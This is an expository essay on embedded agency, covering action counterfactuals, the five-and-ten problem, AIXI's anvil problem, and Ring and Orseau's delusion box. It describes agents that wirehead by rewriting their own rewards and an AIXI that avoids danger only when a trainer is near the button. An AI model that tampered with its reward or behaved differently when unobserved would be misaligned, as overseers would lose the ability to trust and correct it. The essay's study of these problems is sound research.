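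An embedded agent has no such function. Suppose the world is a program that takes no input and the agent is one of its subroutines. When the program runs, the subroutine returns one action, and no other action occurs at that point. An agent that knew the whole program might work out which action it was going to return. If it then asked what would happen if it returned a different one, it would be asking about something it knew to be false. Claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently are called action counterfactuals, and without them it is unclear what choosing the best action would mean.

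### Two bills and a division by zero

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to illustrate the difficulty. An agent that cares only about money can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It should obviously take the 10.

A common way to evaluate an action is to work out what to expect given that one takes it. If $A$ is the action and $B$ a result, the usual definition of conditional probability is

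$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, A)}{P(A)}.$$

If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, taking the 10 has a probability of 0, so the formula gives 0/0 and the agent can't calculate what the 10 is worth. Standard Bayesian models make this hard to avoid because they give probability 1 to every logical truth. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code and its inputs should therefore be certain of its own action.

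This problem comes from the ratio formula for conditional probability. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), points out that an agent might have a probability for a result given an action even if it gives the action a probability of 0, or no probability at all. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), also prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. An agent could then be certain that it won't take the $10 and still believe that taking it would certainly bring $10.

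An agent can suppose that it takes an action it merely happens not to take, and work out what would follow. This doesn't obviously work when the agent can prove from its own source code that it won't take the action, because the supposition then contradicts what it can prove, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant say that such an agent needs to reason about logically impossible "possibilities", which most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover.

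### How a proof can lead to the smaller bill

Their main example is an agent that reasons by proof. The universe is a program that outputs 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent and the universe each have access to the other's source code. The agent runs as follows:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "If the agent returns 5, the universe outputs $x$, and if the agent returns 10, the universe outputs $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10.
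2. If one of the proofs has $x$ greater than $y$, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always returns 5, even though anyone reading the universe's program can see that $x$ should be 5 and $y$ should be 10, and would therefore expect the agent to return 10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$. With $\Box X$ standing for "$X$ is provable",

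$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P.$$

This is surprising, because "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" sounds like something a sound system could say about any sentence. The proof is short:

1. Take a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $L$ is provable, then $P$ is true". A sentence can refer to itself by the same method that lets a program print its own source code.
2. Suppose $L$ is provable. Then "if $L$ is provable, then $P$ is true" is provable as well. The system can also check the proof of $L$, so it can prove that $L$ is provable. Together these give a proof of $P$.
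3. By assumption, if $P$ is provable, it is true. So if $L$ is provable, $P$ is true.
4. But that is exactly what $L$ states, so the system has now proved $L$. It can prove that it has done so, and $P$ follows.

In the five-and-ten problem, let $P$ be the sentence "If the agent returns 5, the universe outputs 5, and if the agent returns 10, the universe outputs 0". If the agent finds a proof of $P$, it will return 5, because 5 is greater than 0, and the universe will output 5. This makes the first half of $P$ true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't return 10, and in logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. The agent can prove this from the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$, and it finds that proof and returns 5. Since the agent's search has a time limit, the full argument needs a version of the theorem for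 proofs of limited length.

The statement the agent proved, "If the agent returns 10, the universe outputs 0", is true only because the agent doesn't return 10. "If the agent returns 10, the moon is made of cheese" is true for the same reason. The mistake is in the agent's program, which uses logical implication to work out what would happen if the agent returned 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. Further reasoning doesn't correct the mistake, and neither does experience, because the agent never returns 10 and so never sees what the universe would have output.

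They admit that the program is slightly rigged, since it returns 5 when it finds a suitable proof and 10 by default. A fairer agent would search for proofs of what each action leads to, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. In this universe it would take the 10, because the genuine proof is very short. But replacing the universe with a more complicated program that provably does the same thing lengthens the genuine proof but barely lengthens the spurious one, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

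An agent whose entire program is "return 10" still takes the best action, and it is as much a part of its universe as the agent that searches for proofs. The five-and-ten problem has a correct answer, unlike the published map, on which no entry could be correct. The example shows that one way of looking for the answer fails, but leaves open whether some general method would find it from inside every such world.

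### Being slightly unsure of one's own action

People often suggest that a real agent would never face this problem. It might know its source code perfectly, but it couldn't be certain that its hardware would run the code correctly, so no action would have a probability of exactly 0.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this often fails. First, an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof about what happens if it does face one. Second, uncertainty can give the agent a well-defined but useless expectation about an action. In their example, an agent nearly always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but the damage would also make it insane, with many other bad consequences. The agent makes a mistake if it goes left because it expects those consequences from going right.

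Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10 to an agent in working order, but a damaged agent gets 0. If the agent goes right only when it is damaged, its expected reward given that it goes right is 0. This figure is correct whether the chance of damage is one in a thousand or one in a billion, but it is 0 only because going right is evidence of damage. To choose well, the agent needs to know what reward going right would cause.

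Now let the agent also go right on purpose, at random, with probability $\varepsilon$, and let $\delta$ be the probability that damage sends it there. The expected reward given that it goes right is

$$\frac{10\,\varepsilon + 0\,\delta}{\varepsilon + \delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand and $\delta$ at one in a billion, the value of going right is 9.99999, and the agent learns that the right path is better. If both are one in a billion, the value is 5. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, it is 0. As the agent becomes more certain that it will go left, the value of going right can approach anything from 0 to 10, depending on how fast the two sources of uncertainty disappear relative to each other. A frictionless plane is a useful ideal because every way of reducing friction leads to the same result. Conditional expectations about one's own actions have no such single limit, so they can't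 serve as a general definition of what an action would bring about.

### Exploring at random

Deliberately taking each action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ addresses the problem better than waiting for accidents. Researchers call this epsilon-exploration. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent can learn realistic counterfactuals this way if it plays similar games often enough and its hypotheses are adequate.

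The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration as a special case and never apply what it learned to its ordinary decisions. One way to ensure this is to make the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too confident about what it will do, which limits what it can know about itself.

Random exploration still gives the wrong answer when the result of an action depends on whether others could foresee it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants somebody who would not steal even if they could get away with it. Suppose the job is worth 1,000 dollars and the goods are worth 300. If the agent steals only when a random draw selects that action, the interviewer can't predict the theft, or may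 see no point in punishing a one-off. The agent keeps the job and the goods, and records a reward of 1,300 for stealing against 1,000 for honesty. But if it adopts stealing as its normal behaviour, the interviewer sees this in the code and doesn't hire it.

Collecting more data would not help, because the data are correct about what happens when the agent steals unpredictably. Reducing $\varepsilon$ doesn't help either, since a rarer theft is no easier to foresee. In both of these examples, the agent needs to know what would happen if it were the kind of agent that acts in a certain way, but a random action shows only what happens when it departs from its usual behaviour.

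### One choice in several places

The interviewer who reads the agent's code has, in effect, a second copy of its decision. The copy is explicit in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two robots with the same experiences and the same source code must each cooperate or defect. The table shows the first robot's rewards.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| First robot cooperates | 2 | 0 |
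| First robot defects | 3 | 1 |

If the robot treats its twin's choice as fixed, defecting is worth 1 more whatever the twin does. But if both robots are deterministic and receive the same inputs, they will make the same choice, so each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Reflective AIXI would defect in a single round against its own copy and get 1, because its hypotheses hold the other machine's choice fixed while its own action varies.

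Demski and Garrabrant observe that the right answer seems to depend on where you draw the boundary around "yourself". You might think you control both robots, or only your own. *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk on the compatibility of choice and determinism, accepts the stranger consequence that it sometimes makes sense to act for the sake of things your action cannot cause.

The choice is harder when the twin is an inexact copy. If the twin makes the same choice as the robot with probability $p$, the expected reward is $2p$ given that the robot cooperates and $3 - 2p$ given that it defects, so cooperation looks better whenever $p$ is above 0.75. But these are conditional expectations, which the cosmic ray example showed can mislead. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies and much less over similar agents, and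 they ask how this would work.

An agent's decision can also occur a second time, in another person's understanding of the agent. In another example, Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is High, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob's own losses are set so that he does best by stating his true probability. Suppose Alice draws a Low card. Showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob says 1/2. But Bob reasons well about Alice. If she is someone who shows Low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a High card. On average, she loses 50 cents if she shows Low cards and 25 cents if she never shows any card.

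Updateless decision theory gets this right by telling the agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant find it elegant, but note that the earlier self has to foresee every possible situation. AIXI's prior covers every situation its hypotheses allow, whereas an agent smaller than its world must be able to think of new situations.

### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

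Philosophers have debated since at least the 1970s whether an agent can predict a choice while making it. Isaac Levi gave one side its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction." The weak version of this thesis says that someone choosing among several options can't be certain which they will take, and the strong version says that they shouldn't assign any probabilities to the options.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) supports the strong version with an argument about bets. Suppose an agent prefers option $a$ to option $b$ and controls which it takes.

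1. Somebody offers the agent a bet that pays 100 dollars if it chooses $a$. The agent can buy the bet and then choose $a$, so any price below 100 gives it a sure profit.
2. Its fair price for the bet is therefore 100, which makes its betting rate 1.
3. If probabilities are the same as fair betting rates, the agent is certain that it will choose $a$.
4. By the weak version of the thesis, an option that the agent is certain not to take is not one of its options. It therefore has only one option, $a$.
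5. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so a principle of rational choice would never rule anything out.

To avoid this result, Levi gives up the assumption that an agent assigns probabilities to its options. He says that such probabilities are not useful in deliberation and that using them to value bets makes principles of choice empty, but he does not say that they are incoherent in themselves.

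Rabinowicz objected that someone may be willing to buy the bet and choose $a$ as a package, but not to buy the bet on its own. A buyer with any doubt about doing $a$ would be wary of paying the full stake. Levi replied that such a person lacks control over $a$ and so isn't really choosing it. Hájek rejects the link between probabilities and bets. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying. A bet on one's own choice similarly interferes with the choice.

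Hájek also has an objection to the argument that doesn't involve bets. An agent can be certain that it will choose rationally and still not know which choice is rational, because working that out takes time. Levi might answer that an ideal agent sees the best option immediately. Hájek responds that such an agent doesn't deliberate, so the thesis should be that "rationality crowds out deliberation". He cites Robert Stalnaker, who said that an agent who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs has no use for deliberation or any other computation.

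This limits what the ideal can describe, but it does not make the ideal incoherent. AIXI's equation specifies an action without describing any process of thinking. An agent that takes the right action at once does not need to deliberate, and its action can still depend on what it wants and believes.

James Joyce, another critic of Levi, holds that deciding gives an agent evidence about its action that nobody else has. On his view, the agent's belief that it will do something is self-fulfilling, because it helps to bring the action about. Hájek agrees that the agent is better placed than an onlooker to assign a probability to the choice. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* argues that much of this dispute is about words. Levi's thesis holds if one measures degrees of belief, as Frank Ramsey did, by the bets an agent would accept. A trivial extension of the model makes the thesis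 fail, and Joyce's rejection of it depends on what he means by "intention", "prediction" and "belief".

Some of the disagreement seems to come from confusing having a prediction with using it. Katia Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the disputed thesis as the claim that it isn't rational to take predictions of one's choice into account. Rabinowicz suggests a version in which one part of the mind predicts the choice while the part that chooses has no access to the prediction. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case in which scientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you it will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict the walk, but you haven't decided on it. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but that view is based on your reasons for acting instead of evidence. Even so, evidence about oneself is sometimes relevant to a decision,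 and *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) concludes that the usual arguments do not justify a blanket ban on using it.

As a dualistic agent, AIXI already obeys Levi's strong thesis. Its equation contains probabilities for percepts given actions but none for the actions themselves, which is the kind of decision theory Levi accepts. An embedded agent would find the thesis much harder to obey. Hájek imagines having a twin who he believes will choose as he does. Any probability he gives to the twin's choice is also a probability for his own, so Levi would have to forbid both. The same applies to anything else closely tied to the choice. If Hájek's wife will worry exactly when he goes to Iraq for his holiday, he can't assign a probability to her worrying either. An agent whose actions leave traces throughout its world would therefore have gaps in its beliefs about much of that world,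 and agents that learn a distribution over their own actions would violate the thesis at every step.

### Whether a perfectly rational agent could know everything

Derek Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that a fully rational and omniscient agent is impossible, and the argument does not depend on any shortage of memory or time. After some revisions, it has three premises:

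1. If an agent is certain that it will do something, on grounds other than its own deliberation, it can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Any perfectly rational agent is able to deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent is certain of everything it will do, on grounds other than its own deliberation.

The words "other than its own deliberation" matter because people often know what they will do because they have decided to do it. Baker has no objection to such knowledge. But an omniscient agent would also know the state of its brain and the laws that govern it, and could deduce its action from these. Baker asks for certainty, not just knowledge, because ordinary knowledge can leave room for deliberation. A writer may know that he never finishes a paper without a deadline and still sensibly think about whether to finish this one.

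To support the first premise, Baker argues that the omniscient agent would have to reason like a fatalist. Suppose it is going to take the 10-dollar bill. It is certain of this, and it can't will that certainty away, because the evidence is conclusive. A perfectly rational agent can't decide to do what it is certain it won't do, so it can't decide to take the 5-dollar bill. Taking the 5 therefore isn't in its power, and taking the 10 is inevitable for it.

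The agent might set its knowledge aside while it deliberates, as a teacher ignores what she knows about her students' taste in music when she marks their essays. Baker replies that this is reasonable only if one can already tell which knowledge is irrelevant or misleading. He is criticising the theory of Michael Smith and others, who explain what a person has reason to do in terms of what an omniscient, perfectly rational version of that person would do or advise. On that theory, nothing counts as relevant until the ideal agent has chosen, so the ideal agent has no grounds for ignoring anything.

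The theory also cannot settle for a nearly perfect agent. One such agent might not know its own future actions, another might be unable to deliberate, and another might deliberate despite knowing what it will decide. These agents could give conflicting advice, and Baker sees no principled way to say which is closest to perfection. If he is right, this ideal also fails the test by degrees, because there is no single way to get closer to it.

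The argument is meant to show that the assumptions themselves conflict, as a proof of impossibility must. Its second premise is the weakest. Perhaps an agent needs only to act from the right beliefs and desires, and deliberation is a safeguard for agents that make mistakes. Baker allows that some versions of the ideal could consistently include this view, though he thinks they lose much of their power to explain what people have reason to do.

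AIXI is an ideal of this less reflective kind. It doesn't examine its motives, because the reward on its input tape fixes its goal. It isn't omniscient, and none of its hypotheses lets it deduce its own action from the state of its brain. It can set aside predictions of its own choice without facing Baker's objection, because the reward gives it a standard that doesn't depend on what it chooses. Baker's argument therefore rules out a different ideal. It would apply to an embedded successor only if that agent had to both be certain of all its future actions and deliberate about them. An embedded successor would still do worse if it ignored predictions of itself, as the would-be security guard does if it forgets that the interviewer can foresee what it will do.

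In *Why the angels cannot choose*, J. McKenzie Alexander (2012) proves that an ideally rational agent whose preferences satisfy a set of constraints, which he calls arguably natural, must be indifferent among entire families of goods and therefore can't choose among them. This obstacle to choice has nothing to do with prediction. He takes the result as an upper limit on how far one can idealise an agent before the concept of choice is weakened.

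Indifference can be harmless. Hájek points out that someone who likes red and white wine equally can toss a coin. But indifference is a problem when it extends to goods that a sensible agent would want to tell apart, because a standard of rationality that ranks them all equal gives no guidance. Alexander's result shows that idealising an agent further can stop the ideal from guiding choice. However, the result holds only for agents that meet his constraints, and AIXI's definition imposes no comparable constraints on which goods bring which rewards. Two goods can bring AIXI different rewards just because the designer of its environment set the rewards that way.

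### Who draws the counterfactuals

One reply to all these puzzles is that there are no facts about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. On this view, whoever models the agent chooses what to vary and what to hold fixed, so it is a mistake to look for the correct counterfactuals.

Demski and Garrabrant accept part of this. They suggest that examples of correct reasoning are easy to write down from outside because an outsider's view is always dualistic. Anyone who describes the five-and-ten problem and then tries different agents in it has already solved most of the problem by dividing the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes. The agent can't observe that division from inside.

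But they deny that calling counterfactuals subjective removes the problem, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions, and nobody has explained what it is. A person who knows that she will take the 10 dollars may have an absurd idea of what would be true if she took the 5, perhaps that she would have to be blind, but she still sees that taking the 5 would be worse. The proof-searching agent has equally absurd ideas about taking the 10, and because of them it takes the 5. If counterfactuals were purely a matter of taste, there would be no reason to call the proof-searching agent mistaken.

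The reply is more convincing in some cases than in others. In the five-and-ten problem, if we cut the agent out of its universe and try other programs in its place, the programs that return 10 do better. The security guard's case also has a clear answer if we vary the whole program that the interviewer reads, rather than a single act. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the answer depends on whether we replace the program in one robot or in both. A designer who can replace it in both does best to install a program that cooperates, but a designer who can replace it in only one, while the other keeps running the old program, does best to install one that defects. Both calculations are correct, and the description of the two robots does not determine which one a robot should use to work out what would happen if it cooperated.

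## Agents that the world can damage, rewrite or destroy

A designer, a power surge or a careless repair can change a robot's program. AIXI's definition assumes that its policy never changes in this way, but a machine running AIXI would follow that policy only as long as the machine worked.

### The anvil problem

Suppose a device powerful enough to compute AIXI's policy controlled a robot with a camera and two arms. The robot could drop an anvil on the box that contains the device, which would end the robot's reasoning. But AIXI considers only which percepts would follow, and its choices don't depend on the box in any of its hypotheses. It might therefore drop the anvil to see what happens. Researchers call this the anvil problem.

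*The Problem with AIXI* presents the argument as a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for the writer and for the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Rob argues that AIXI fails because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable. Xia suggests adding a scanner that reads the robot's own transistors, so that AIXI can learn how its hardware relates to its behaviour. Rob answers that the scanner only gives AIXI more percepts to predict. AIXI could forecast every reading from its memory cells and still not expect that damaging the cells would corrupt its memories.

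People learn about their own deaths from the deaths of others, because they see themselves as the same kind of being. AIXI could learn that anvils stop other robots from moving, but none of its hypotheses treat one of those robots as the source of AIXI's own choices.

AIXI can consider the possibility that its percepts will stop. As a reader of *The Problem with AIXI* points out, its hypotheses include programs that at some point run for ever without printing anything more. The version of the argument that denies this therefore goes too far. Rob's argument from simplicity is better. A program that matches everything AIXI has seen and then stops printing when the anvil lands is longer than one that matches everything and carries on. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the program that stops has about a millionth of the weight of the other. AIXI's experience can't have changed that ratio,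 because both programs have predicted the same percepts so far.

This means that AIXI assigns a low but nonzero probability to the end of its percepts. Even without expecting them to end, AIXI would leave the anvil alone if it expected a black picture and no more reward. It could learn to expect that from less serious accidents.

### What training can supply

Xia therefore proposes a training period in which trainers lower the robot's reward whenever it approaches a danger and arrange near misses that harm it without destroying it. AIXI is extremely good at generalising, so after eight dangers that each lowered its reward more the closer it got, it should recognise a ninth.

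Rob replies that small, temporary punishments teach AIXI to avoid only small, temporary punishments. Suppose AIXI loses 5 points for walking to the edge of a cliff and gives a 1 per cent probability to a prize of 1,000 points at the bottom. The prize adds 10 points to the expected reward of jumping, so AIXI jumps unless it also expects to lose many points from the fall. AIXI might also learn that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button, and go to the edge when nobody is there.

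These are failures of learning, and a learner that understood its place in the world well could make them too. It might know that its brain is in its head and still not know what is at the bottom of the cliff. Another reader of the dialogue remarks that his own children would have been maimed or killed long ago if their parents had not watched over them. More varied training should also gradually reduce such mistakes, as one would expect if the ideal's only problem is that it is impractical.

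A third reader, who had discussed the problem with Hutter, reports that he doesn't expect it to matter in practice. In this account, AIXI would watch its own hand through the camera and build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

AIXI can represent a world in which its actions have no further effect, which for a robot under an anvil has the same consequences as death. It can't represent a world in which it goes on acting but chooses worse because of damage, or better because of an upgrade, because its planning assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Suppose a blow to the head would leave the robot able to move but unable to plan. AIXI would account for the dent but not for the bad decisions that followed. It would likewise assign no value to a faster processor unless its trainers rewarded it for installing one.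 Rob similarly objects that AIXI would learn which upgrades please its trainers but not what upgrades are for.

### When something overrides the agent's actions

In *Anvil Problem*, Fox mentions Cole Wyeth's argument that a careful redefinition of AIXI might patch the problem in practice. The argument concerns what AIXI should do after an action it didn't choose. AIXI's equation specifies what the agent does in histories that its own choices can produce. The equation has to be extended to cover histories in which something else has interfered, and there is more than one way to extend it.

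Suppose a technician's probe makes the robot go right when AIXI chooses left, and left when it chooses right, whenever a red light is on. Under the obvious extension, AIXI updates its beliefs using the record of what the robot did. If AIXI chose left, the record shows "right" and the percepts are the usual ones for going right, so AIXI has nothing to explain. It treats the swap as a video game player would treat a friend taking over the controller for one move, which is no evidence about the rules of the game.

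In Wyeth's version, the agent ignores the recorded actions and works out what it would have chosen. If $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with some fixed way of breaking ties, and $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ are the percepts, the reconstructed actions are

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}).$$

This agent finds that it chose left but received the percepts that go with right. After a few such episodes it will conclude that the red light reverses its actions, and while the light is on it can choose the opposite of the action it wants.

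Wyeth proves that the method works for interference in general. Let $\mu$ be the environment and $f$ a rule that turns intended actions into actual ones, perhaps at random. Combining the two gives a single environment, $\mu_f$, which takes the intended actions as input. Wyeth's agent, acting in $\mu$ with $f$ interfering, receives every series of percepts with the same probability as an undisturbed AIXI would in $\mu_f$. If $f$ and $\mu$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is one of AIXI's ordinary hypotheses. Engineers could therefore tamper harmlessly with the robot's circuits and let the agent learn that physical changes to them affect what the robot does. The agent would then have good reason to expect an anvil to interfere with its actions permanently.

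The proof covers interference between the agent's choice of action and the limb that carries it out. The agent must reconstruct its choices correctly, and damage to the device that does this would make the reconstruction wrong. A real machine would also only approximate AIXI. Wyeth thinks that an approximation given more computing power might treat its earlier, poorer choices as a kind of interference and so learn to value computing power, but he has not been able to prove this.

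One way to let an agent rewrite itself is to connect its output to its own source code. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* considers doing this with AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, and finds that the result is no longer AIXItl. Even if it counts as AIXItl for the first step, it would begin with no good model of self-modification, so its replacement would very probably do nothing useful.

### Death as missing probability

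The programs that fall silent provide AIXI with a way to represent death, although nobody designed them for the purpose. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. Let $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ be the probability that environment $\nu$ returns percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$. The probability of death at that step is whatever is missing from the total:

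$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

If only two percepts are possible, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the missing 0.1 is the probability of death. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as it would if the missing probability led to a state with a reward of 0 for ever.

Adding the same amount to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does, but here it can, because the value of death stays at 0 while the value of staying alive changes. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent can expect an average of 0.3 per cycle if it stays alive. It avoids death, which is worth 0. If 1 is then subtracted from every reward, staying alive is worth −0.7 per cycle and the agent prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its environment and has an action that kills it with certainty. They suggest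 that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, since such an agent would destroy itself once it could, though they admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and surviving can make it underestimate the danger. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 in every cycle, and AIXI also considers a safe environment that is identical except that it never kills. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis against the safe one by 0.9. If the two start with equal odds, the safe one is favoured by about 100 to 1 after 44 cycles. Only about one agent in a hundred survives that long, but each one that does is nearly certain that it is safe. Only the agent's death would contradict this belief, and the agent can't observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's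 estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, approaches zero whatever the true chance is.

AIXI can still believe that actions it doesn't take would kill it. If jumping off a cliff is fatal and staying put is perfectly safe, an AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal. Martin and colleagues point out that AIXI therefore learns that it will live for ever, but not necessarily that no action could kill it.

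In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability has much to do with death, since they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops printing has failed to make a prediction, and one could equally treat the missing probability as ignorance. The agent might then consider every way of assigning the missing probability and assume the worst.

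The choice of reading changes the best action in one of their examples. Action 1 is safe and brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but half the time the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for 1/2, the next for 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If silence means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If silence means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 in every later cycle, because this environment has no smaller reward. That adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, so action 2 is better. Under the second reading, the sign of the rewards also stops mattering, because raising or lowering all the rewards shifts the worst case by the same amount. So the behaviour that Martin and colleagues describe comes from one reading of AIXI's mathematics, and the mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer that reading.

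### The delusion box

The world can also damage an agent's inputs, and the agent may want it to. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", a device that all observations pass through before they reach the agent. The box initially changes nothing, but the agent can program it to alter the observations in any way. Ring and Orseau consider four agents, each based on AIXI but with a different aim.

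| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The rewards it receives | Sets every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged by its observations | Produces the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
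| Knowledge-seeking | How many hypotheses its observations rule out | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't even need to be sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be its probability that it has found a working box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if the agent would get the full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

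$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average of 0.5 will use the box once it is about 67 per cent sure of it. The knowledge-seeking agent has no motive to use the box, because it can learn nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results informally rather than proving them, and their result about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment.

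So far these agents are immortal and have nothing to lose by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, although an infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs it. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a simpleton that always receives a reward of 0. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can get the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent is worse off, because it has to blind itself to make its observations predictable, and then it can't see threats coming.

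AIXI can represent the delusion box, because a world that lets the agent alter its own percepts is still a program that turns actions into percepts, and so is among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI also makes no mistake by its own standard when it uses the box, since it is supposed to maximise only the reward on its input tape. The problem is that aim, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining the agent's aim in terms of its model of the environment instead of its inputs. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one may harm itself whatever its aim. AIXI's reliance on its reward channel is therefore a feature of one design, and designers can replace it without giving up the ideal of a perfectly rational agent.

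### An agent that the world computes

Ring and Orseau's mortal agents still relied on an outside device for their computation. Orseau and Ring remove the device in a later paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They begin with Legg's measure of intelligence, by which AIXI scores highest, and object that a machine built to this standard would compute for ever and never act. They then change the standard in stages.

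1. Limit the agent's resources. In each cycle the agent has a fixed number of computing steps and a fixed amount of memory. Within those limits it produces an action and the program that it will use in the next cycle. The best agent is the program that does best among those the machine can run, a standard that Stuart Russell called bounded optimality.
2. Put the agent's program and memory in the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that it will actually have, which may be different. An outside device still runs each program, and for the moment there is no limit on how much it can compute.
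3. Drop the separate channels. Since the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, including what a camera would show, the theory no longer needs actions and percepts as separate things.
4. Let the environment run the program as well. The agent gets as much computing time as the world's own workings provide.

AIXI's kind of superiority is already hard to sustain at the second stage. For any reward-seeking agent, there is an environment that detects its code, gives it no reward and gives every other agent the maximum reward. So no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

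At the last stage the agent is a string of bits somewhere in the world's computation. Let $\pi_1$ be the bits that make up the agent at the start, and $\pi_t$ the contents of its part of the world at step $t$. The best agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr],$$

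where $\Pi^{l}$ is the set of programs of at most $l$ bits, $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, $u$ assigns a value to the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. Without the limit on length, the best initial program might be infinitely long. Where AIXI's equation has a maximum at every step, this one has a single maximum, at the beginning. After that there are only sums, since the world works out everything else.

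Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells and scores 1 for each step that a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Patterns called gliders drift in from outside and can destroy the heart. If an unprotected heart has a 10 per cent chance of being hit at each step, it lasts 10 steps on average. If the agent's program builds a shield that halves the risk, the heart lasts 20 steps on average. If the square is big enough, the best program may have to learn about its surroundings and respond to them intelligently.

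There are only finitely many programs of at most $l$ bits, so at least one of them has the highest value. The definition therefore describes an ideal that an embedded agent can meet without contradiction. It also eliminates the anvil problem, because a program that lets an anvil destroy it scores badly. But the definition has drawbacks, and critics have objected to it on two grounds.

One complaint is that the definition relies on a designer outside the world who compares all the possible initial programs and installs the best one. Orseau and Ring accept that only whoever writes $\pi_1$ exercises genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too. The problem of the action counterfactual therefore returns for the programmers. If a rival team in the same world reasons exactly as they do, both teams will install the same program, so the programmers face the twin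 prisoner's dilemma. Orseau and Ring say that their framework avoids the self-reference that arises when an agent calculates the effects of its own calculations, because it just scores each program by what happens. That is a fair answer if the aim is to grade agents, but it doesn't help an agent or a programmer who has to make a decision from inside the world.

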